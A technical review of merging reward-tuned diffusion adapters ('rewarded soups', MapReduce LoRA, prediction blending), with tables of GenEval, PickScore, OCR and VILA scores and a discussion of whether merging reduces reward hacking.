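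Ban and colleagues also averaged factors directly in some merges. One was a soup of two checkpoints from a single run, whose factors should be similar because the later checkpoint was trained from the earlier one. Another combined two separate PickScore runs and still improved on both. They don't report merging the same pair both ways, so their results don't show how much damage the cross terms do in FLUX.2.

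### What a soup assumes about its ingredients

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) introduced weight averaging across models tuned on different rewards in *Rewarded soups*. They train one model per reward, all from the same pretrained weights, then choose the mixing coefficients by testing a range of them. Multi-objective training instead fixes a weighted sum of the rewards beforehand, so it needs a new run for every weighting.

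The method depends on linear mode connectivity. For mixing weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, every reward R must satisfy

R(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂) ≥ w₁R(θ₁) + w₂R(θ₂)

Rame and colleagues' working hypothesis is that, on the straight line between the two tuned models, each reward is at least the weighted average of its values at the ends. They also adopt a stronger hypothesis, that the interpolated models are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other weights could raise one reward without lowering another. They attribute the first property to the shared pretrained weights, which keep the tuned models close together. Models trained from scratch lack this property. In tests on news summarisation and image captioning, it still held when training was twice as long.

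For quadratic rewards, they also bound how far the best soup can fall below the best possible weights. The bound depends on M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction. Suppose each tuned model scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, and the user values the rewards equally. The best soup then averages 0.75 across the two rewards. If M = 1, no other weights do better. If M = 2, the best possible average is at most 0.78, and if M = 10 it is at most 0.92. A soup uses the same mixing ratio in every direction in weight space, so it loses most where one reward is steep and the other nearly flat.

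The best mixing weights also need not match how much the user values each reward. Suppose a model has one parameter, reward 1 peaks at 0 with curvature 1, and reward 2 peaks at 1 with curvature 9. The sum of the rewards peaks at 0.9, but averaging the two fine-tuned models equally gives 0.5. Reaching 0.9 requires mixing weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which are proportional to the curvatures. It is therefore better to sweep the mixing ratio than to set it to the relative importance of the rewards.

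### The first image experiments

Rame and colleagues tested soups on a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters and two aesthetic reward models, *ava*, trained on 250,000 images, and *cafe*, trained on 3,500 real-life and manga images. The base model generated 10,000 images. For each reward, they discarded the lower-scoring half and trained about 10% of the weights on the rest, counting high-reward images more heavily. They then scored 1,000 images generated from held-out captions.

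The soups gave a better trade-off than multi-objective training. A soup with 10% or 20% of the *cafe* model also scored higher on *ava* than the model tuned on *ava* alone, so the merge improved both rewards. However, this was an easy test. Training used a single batch of images from the base model and never sampled from the tuned one, which probably kept the updates small.

Multi-objective training beat the soup when a third reward was added. This reward came from a detector that estimated how likely a picture was to be safe for work, and it tended to favour low-quality pictures. Rame and colleagues suggest that conflicting rewards push the tuned weights further apart, which can break the connectivity, and differ more in curvature, which loosens the bound. They propose first training on all the rewards together, then tuning that shared model on each reward separately and merging the results.

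Later in 2023, Clark and colleagues mixed their HPSv2 and PickScore adapters in the grids mentioned earlier. Half of the sixteen pairs of coefficients in such a grid add up to more than 1, which no soup allows. The grids contain sample pictures, which show how the two styles mix but not how much of either reward remains.

Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, introduced AlignProp, which backpropagates the reward through a randomly chosen number of sampling steps. They tuned LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and mixed one trained for aesthetics with one trained for compressibility, which favours pictures that compress into small files. They claim that a weighted average of the adapters maximises the same weighted average of the rewards. This claim is stronger than the theory supports, because in the one-weight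 example, averaging the weights equally misses the maximum of the equally averaged rewards by a wide margin.

### How much of each reward survives

*MapReduce LoRA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures. It tunes adapters for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev on three rewards: GenEval, PickScore and OCR, which measures how accurately the model draws requested text. The method alternates merging with further training, and the paper lists scores for many mixing ratios after each merge. The scores after the first merge are those of ordinary rewarded soups, because until then each adapter had been trained separately, starting from the base model. The equal-weight score also matches the result the paper reports for rewarded soups elsewhere.

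The table shows soups of the GenEval and PickScore adapters after that first merge. The PickScore adapter has the rest of the weight.

| Weight on GenEval adapter | SD 3.5: GenEval | SD 3.5: PickScore | FLUX: GenEval | FLUX: PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 23.36 | 0.70 | 23.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 23.23 | 0.74 | 23.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 23.08 | 0.77 | 23.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 22.92 | 0.79 | 23.22 |
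| 0.5 | 0.85 | 22.55 | 0.83 | 22.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 22.23 | 0.86 | 22.45 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 21.85 | 0.90 | 22.06 |

For Stable Diffusion 3.5, both scores change almost linearly with the merge ratio. Across the eleven ratios Chen and colleagues tested, PickScore stays within 0.08 of the straight line between its two end values, or about 5% of the difference between them. GenEval stays within about 0.02 of its own line, which is close to its standard error of about 0.015 on 553 test cases. PickScore falls slightly below its line when the GenEval adapter has a weight of 0.4 or more, which is a small violation of the connectivity condition.

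The quadratic model predicts that the equal soup keeps 75% of each adapter's advantage over the other, but the observed shares are 53% for GenEval and 46% for PickScore. They may be lower because training stopped before the rewards peaked, in which case each reward would rise almost in proportion to its adapter's weight in the soup. Cross terms may also have weakened the soups if the LoRA factors were averaged rather than their products, which Chen and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't specify.

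On FLUX, the trade-off is better near the PickScore end. Giving the GenEval adapter a fifth of the weight gains 35% of the GenEval difference between the two adapters and loses 11% of the PickScore difference. A user who mainly wants high PickScore could therefore add a small share of the GenEval adapter while losing little PickScore.

With more rewards, each adapter gets a smaller weight in the merge. The equal-weight soup of all three Stable Diffusion 3.5 adapters scores 0.79 on GenEval, 22.28 on PickScore and 0.81 on OCR. Averaging the three adapters' individual scores on each metric gives 0.79, 22.34 and 0.77. The soup keeps only 31% of the PickScore adapter's gain over the base model.

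### Merging after every round of training

MapReduce LoRA is designed to recover what a single merge loses. Each round trains one adapter per reward from the same weights, averages the adapters and adds the average to the base weights. The next round trains new adapters from the updated weights. Chen and colleagues used four rounds for images. The table compares the result with the base model, the PickScore adapter alone, the soup and joint training, in which one adapter is trained on all three sets of prompts. VILA is an aesthetic score that none of the runs trained on.

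| Model | GenEval | PickScore | OCR | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5, base | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.60 | 6.03 |
| SD 3.5, PickScore adapter | 0.76 | 23.36 | 0.72 | 6.76 |
| SD 3.5, equal soup | 0.79 | 22.28 | 0.81 | 6.19 |
| SD 3.5, joint training | 0.91 | 22.07 | 0.94 | 6.11 |
| SD 3.5, MapReduce LoRA | 0.90 | 22.55 | 0.92 | 6.27 |
| FLUX, base | 0.67 | 22.01 | 0.57 | 6.63 |
| FLUX, PickScore adapter | 0.70 | 23.57 | 0.72 | 5.51 |
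| FLUX, equal soup | 0.77 | 22.50 | 0.87 | 6.65 |
| FLUX, joint training | 0.88 | 22.03 | 0.93 | 6.51 |
| FLUX, MapReduce LoRA | 0.89 | 22.95 | 0.96 | 6.57 |

MapReduce LoRA beats the soup on all three trained rewards for both models. Joint training matches it on GenEval and OCR but hardly raises PickScore, perhaps because the other two rewards are easier to improve and dominate the updates.

Part of the advantage over the soup comes from extra training. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the four rounds add up to 20,200 steps across the three rewards, while the soup uses the 10,200 steps of the first round. But frequent merging also helps when the total number of steps is the same. In that comparison, Chen and colleagues found that merging ten times instead of once raised GenEval by 11.8%, PickScore by 1.6% and OCR by 10.7%. Merging four times gave nearly all of the GenEval and OCR gains.

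They offer a proof that the rounds converge to a point where the average reward can't improve further. The proof models each round as training with a penalty on the squared distance from that round's starting weights. In the one-weight example, with the weakest penalty the proof allows, repeated rounds settle at 0.83, much nearer the optimum of 0.9 than the fully trained soup's 0.5. The claim that the rounds converge to the optimum itself is therefore too strong, though the gap closes as each round becomes shorter.

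Adding the merged adapters to the base weights after each round makes it harder to move the final model back toward the original. Disabling the last adapter undoes only that round, so scaling the whole update requires the original checkpoint or the merged adapters from every round. The KL penalty also uses the latest merged model as its reference in each round, so it limits the change per round but not the total distance from the original model.

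### Soups of two reward recipes

Ban and colleagues merged two runs that shared most of their rewards. Both runs used a human preference model, a check that the picture contains what the prompt asks for, and a check for unrequested additions. One run also had vetoes that removed any positive preference reward if a detector found garbled text or an unwanted drift toward photorealism. The equal-weight soup therefore combines a run that could earn preference reward despite these faults with one that could not when the detector caught them.

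They tried this with two preference models, PickScore and one trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where people compare pictures without knowing which models made them. The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash, as judge, preferred each model's pictures to the base model's on 1,000 prompts.

| Model | Arena preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Run without vetoes | 64.2% | 58.1% |
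| Run with vetoes | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Soup of two checkpoints from one run | 64.4% | 56.1% |
| Soup of both runs | 66.0% | 62.6% |

Each figure has a 95% interval of about ±2.5 points. The gain with the Arena model is within that uncertainty, while the gain with PickScore is clearer. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the soups beat their better parents by only 0.5 and 1.2 points. Ban and colleagues picked the best checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts, which could favour any of these models. However, the soup also led on 791 prompts from another collection, scoring 60.1% against 56.3% for each parent.

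The soup received an Arena rating of 1202 in live votes, compared with 1190 for the run without vetoes and 1133 for the base model. Its 12-point lead over the run without vetoes corresponds to winning about 52% of direct comparisons, and is smaller than the 13-point uncertainty in the soup's rating alone. Most of the improvement over the base model therefore came from training, and the gain from the soup could be noise.

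The single-run soup tests whether averaging any two checkpoints is enough. With the Arena model the test is confounded, because the soup of both runs averaged the updates exactly while the single-run soup averaged the factors. With PickScore both soups averaged the factors, and the soup of both runs did 6.5 points better. This supports Ban and colleagues' view that different reward recipes complement each other. The two Arena parents clearly lost to the base model on 204 and 234 prompts, with only 92 prompts in common. But some of that difference would appear even between two runs with identical rewards, and the paper used only one random seed.

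### Mixing predictions from several tuned models

Prediction blending also extends to several rewards. Diffusion Blend approximates the change that tuning makes to the sampling drift as proportional to the reward. Under this approximation, the change for w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ is the weighted sum of the changes for r₁ and r₂. The sampler can therefore run both tuned models at each step and mix their outputs with weights w₁ and w₂.

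Cheng and colleagues found that blending the models' predictions worked better than averaging their weights, and Rame and colleagues saw the same in image captioning. Rame and colleagues also show that averaging weights approximates blending predictions, with an error that grows roughly with the square of the distance between the two tuned models. Blending should therefore help most after long training runs on unrelated rewards, where weight averaging is most likely to fail.

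Each additional reward adds a network call per step. The sampler can avoid the extra calls by choosing one model at random at each step, as described earlier. This is a good alternative when a soup loses too much.

### Whether merging reduces reward hacking

Suppose the two runs learned some changes in common, C, and others that are specific to each reward, D₁ and D₂. The equal soup is then

½(C + D₁) + ½(C + D₂) = C + ½D₁ + ½D₂

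Averaging two adapters keeps their common part C at full strength and halves their specific parts D₁ and D₂. This reduces reward hacking if the real improvements are in C and the faults are in D₁ and D₂. HPSv2 and PickScore use the same version of CLIP, so some of their faults are probably in C and would remain at full strength after merging. GenEval and OCR check objects and text, so their faults should overlap less with PickScore's.

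Chen and colleagues report one case in which the equal soup reversed a drop in VILA score. The FLUX adapter tuned on PickScore lowered VILA from 6.63 to 5.51, and the soup brought it back to 6.65. But with Stable Diffusion 3.5, the PickScore adapter raised VILA from 6.03 to 6.76, and the soup kept only 0.16 points of that 0.72-point gain. The soup diluted the adapter's effect in both cases, whether that effect was harmful or useful.

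Repairing FLUX may not require merging. The soup applied the PickScore update at a third of its strength, and scaling that adapter alone to s = 0.33 might have restored the VILA score just as well. Chen and colleagues' mixing ratios always add up to 1, so they have no results for a single adapter scaled down. Ban and colleagues use half of each update in their soups and don't make this comparison either.

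Scaling one adapter can't replace merging when the user wants a model that does well on both rewards. In Rame and colleagues' captioning experiment, interpolating the tuned models back toward the pretrained model covered only a small part of the trade-off curve between the two rewards.

Merging also doesn't generally prevent loss of variety. A weighted sum of two rewards that each score one picture at a time still scores one picture at a time, so without a KL penalty its optimum is again a single picture per prompt. VILA and the pairwise comparisons in Ban and colleagues' tests also evaluate one picture at a time, so they can't detect this collapse.

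A user with two adapters can test for both problems by generating images with the same seeds from each adapter alone at s = 0.5, 0.7 and 1, and from the equal soup at total strengths of 0.7 and 1. The comparison needs both training rewards, a held-out reward unrelated to either, and the DreamSim distance between images from different seeds. If one of the scaled adapters does as well as the soup on all four measures, adding the second adapter gave no benefit over scaling.
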